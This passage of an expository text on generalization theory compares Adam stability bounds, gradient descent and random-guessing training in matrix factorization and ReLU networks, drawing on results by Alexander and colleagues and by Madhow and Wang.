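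The bound also depends on a lower limit for $v_t$. When a network fits its training data, its gradients and $v_t$ approach zero, so only $\epsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero. With $v_t = 0$, $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ and $G = \beta = 1$, the bound grows like $T$ to the power of about $10^{12}c$. For plain gradient descent, by contrast, vanishing gradients improved the stability bounds.

### Does the optimizer matter?

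All these bounds explain generalization by a property of the training algorithm, but some researchers doubt that the algorithm is responsible. The volume hypothesis holds that, among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up far more volume than those that do not, so any reasonable training method would probably find a good solution.

One way to test this is to replace gradient descent with guessing, drawing random weights until a set fits the training data. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) describes conflicting experiments. Chiang and colleagues found that guessing generalized about as well as gradient descent and improved with width. Peleg and Hein identified confounding factors in that comparison. In their own experiments, guessing did worse than gradient descent, and greater width helped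 gradient descent but not guessing.

Alexander and colleagues settled the question for matrix factorization, a simple model in which the learner must recover a low-rank matrix from a limited number of linear measurements, such as some of its entries. The learner represents the matrix as a product of weight matrices, possibly with an activation between them, and generalizes well if it predicts the measurements it has not seen. They proved that with odd activations such as the hyperbolic tangent, or no activation, guessing generalizes worse as the width grows. In the limit of infinite width, it does no better than drawing random weights once and ignoring the data.

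In the linear case, each entry of the product is a sum over all the neurons, so in a very wide network the entries of a random product behave like independent normal variables. Selecting random products that match the measured entries therefore gives no information about the other entries. Gradient descent from small initial weights does recover low-rank matrices in this setting, so the model provably generalizes because of the optimizer.

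Depth has the opposite effect. For linear networks with suitably normalized random weights, Alexander and colleagues proved that guessing improves with depth until it generalizes perfectly. A single direction dominates the product of many random matrices, so deep random networks already tend to produce low-rank solutions.

However, gradient descent does not succeed on this problem in the kernel regime. For a very wide two-layer linear factorization with the scaling $1/\sqrt m$, the NTK of two measurements is proportional to their inner product, so training on some measurements leaves the predictions for all measurements perpendicular to them unchanged, as guessing does. The advantage of gradient descent comes from runs in which the weights change by much more than their initial size, and the weak convexity bounds do not cover those runs.

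Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a result in favour of guessing. They consider ReLU networks of width $W$ and depth $D$ with weights in a bounded interval, and draw weights uniformly from all those that fit the training data to within a small tolerance. If a much smaller network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can represent the true function, the probability of a wrong prediction on new data is at most of order

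$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n},$$

up to logarithms. The large network can imitate the small one in a great many ways. It has to use only $w$ neurons per layer, and it can do this by fixing, approximately, the roughly $wW$ weights that lead into them. The remaining weights, which are the vast majority if $W$ is much larger than $w$, are free. The good solutions therefore fill a fraction of the volume that shrinks exponentially in $wWD$. A function that errs with probability $p$ fits $n$ random examples with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is much smaller than that fraction once $pn$ exceeds a multiple of $wWD$.

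With $W = 100$, $D = 10$, $w = 5$, $d = 3$ and 50,000 examples, the bound is 0.3, ignoring constants and logarithms, even though the network has about 100,000 weights. The theorem also allows corrupted labels, but if a fixed fraction of the labels is wrong, the bound is of order $W$ times that fraction, so at $W = 100$ it is useless when 1% are wrong. Nobody could run this algorithm on a network of useful size, and Madhow and Wang use it only to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the optimizer.

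The results are compatible because, for a fixed number of examples, Madhow and Wang's bound becomes useless as the width grows, which is the limit in which Alexander and colleagues prove that guessing fails in their model. The architecture may be enough for generalization in a moderately wide network with plenty of data, but in a very wide network the choice of algorithm can determine whether the network generalizes. The stability bounds for gradient descent do not get worse with width.

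Guessing also shows that a bound on the distance between weights is sufficient for generalization but not necessary. The weights from two independent random draws are usually far apart, even if both networks make nearly the same predictions. By the swapping argument, a guessing algorithm that generalizes well must have stable losses on average, even though its weights are not stable.
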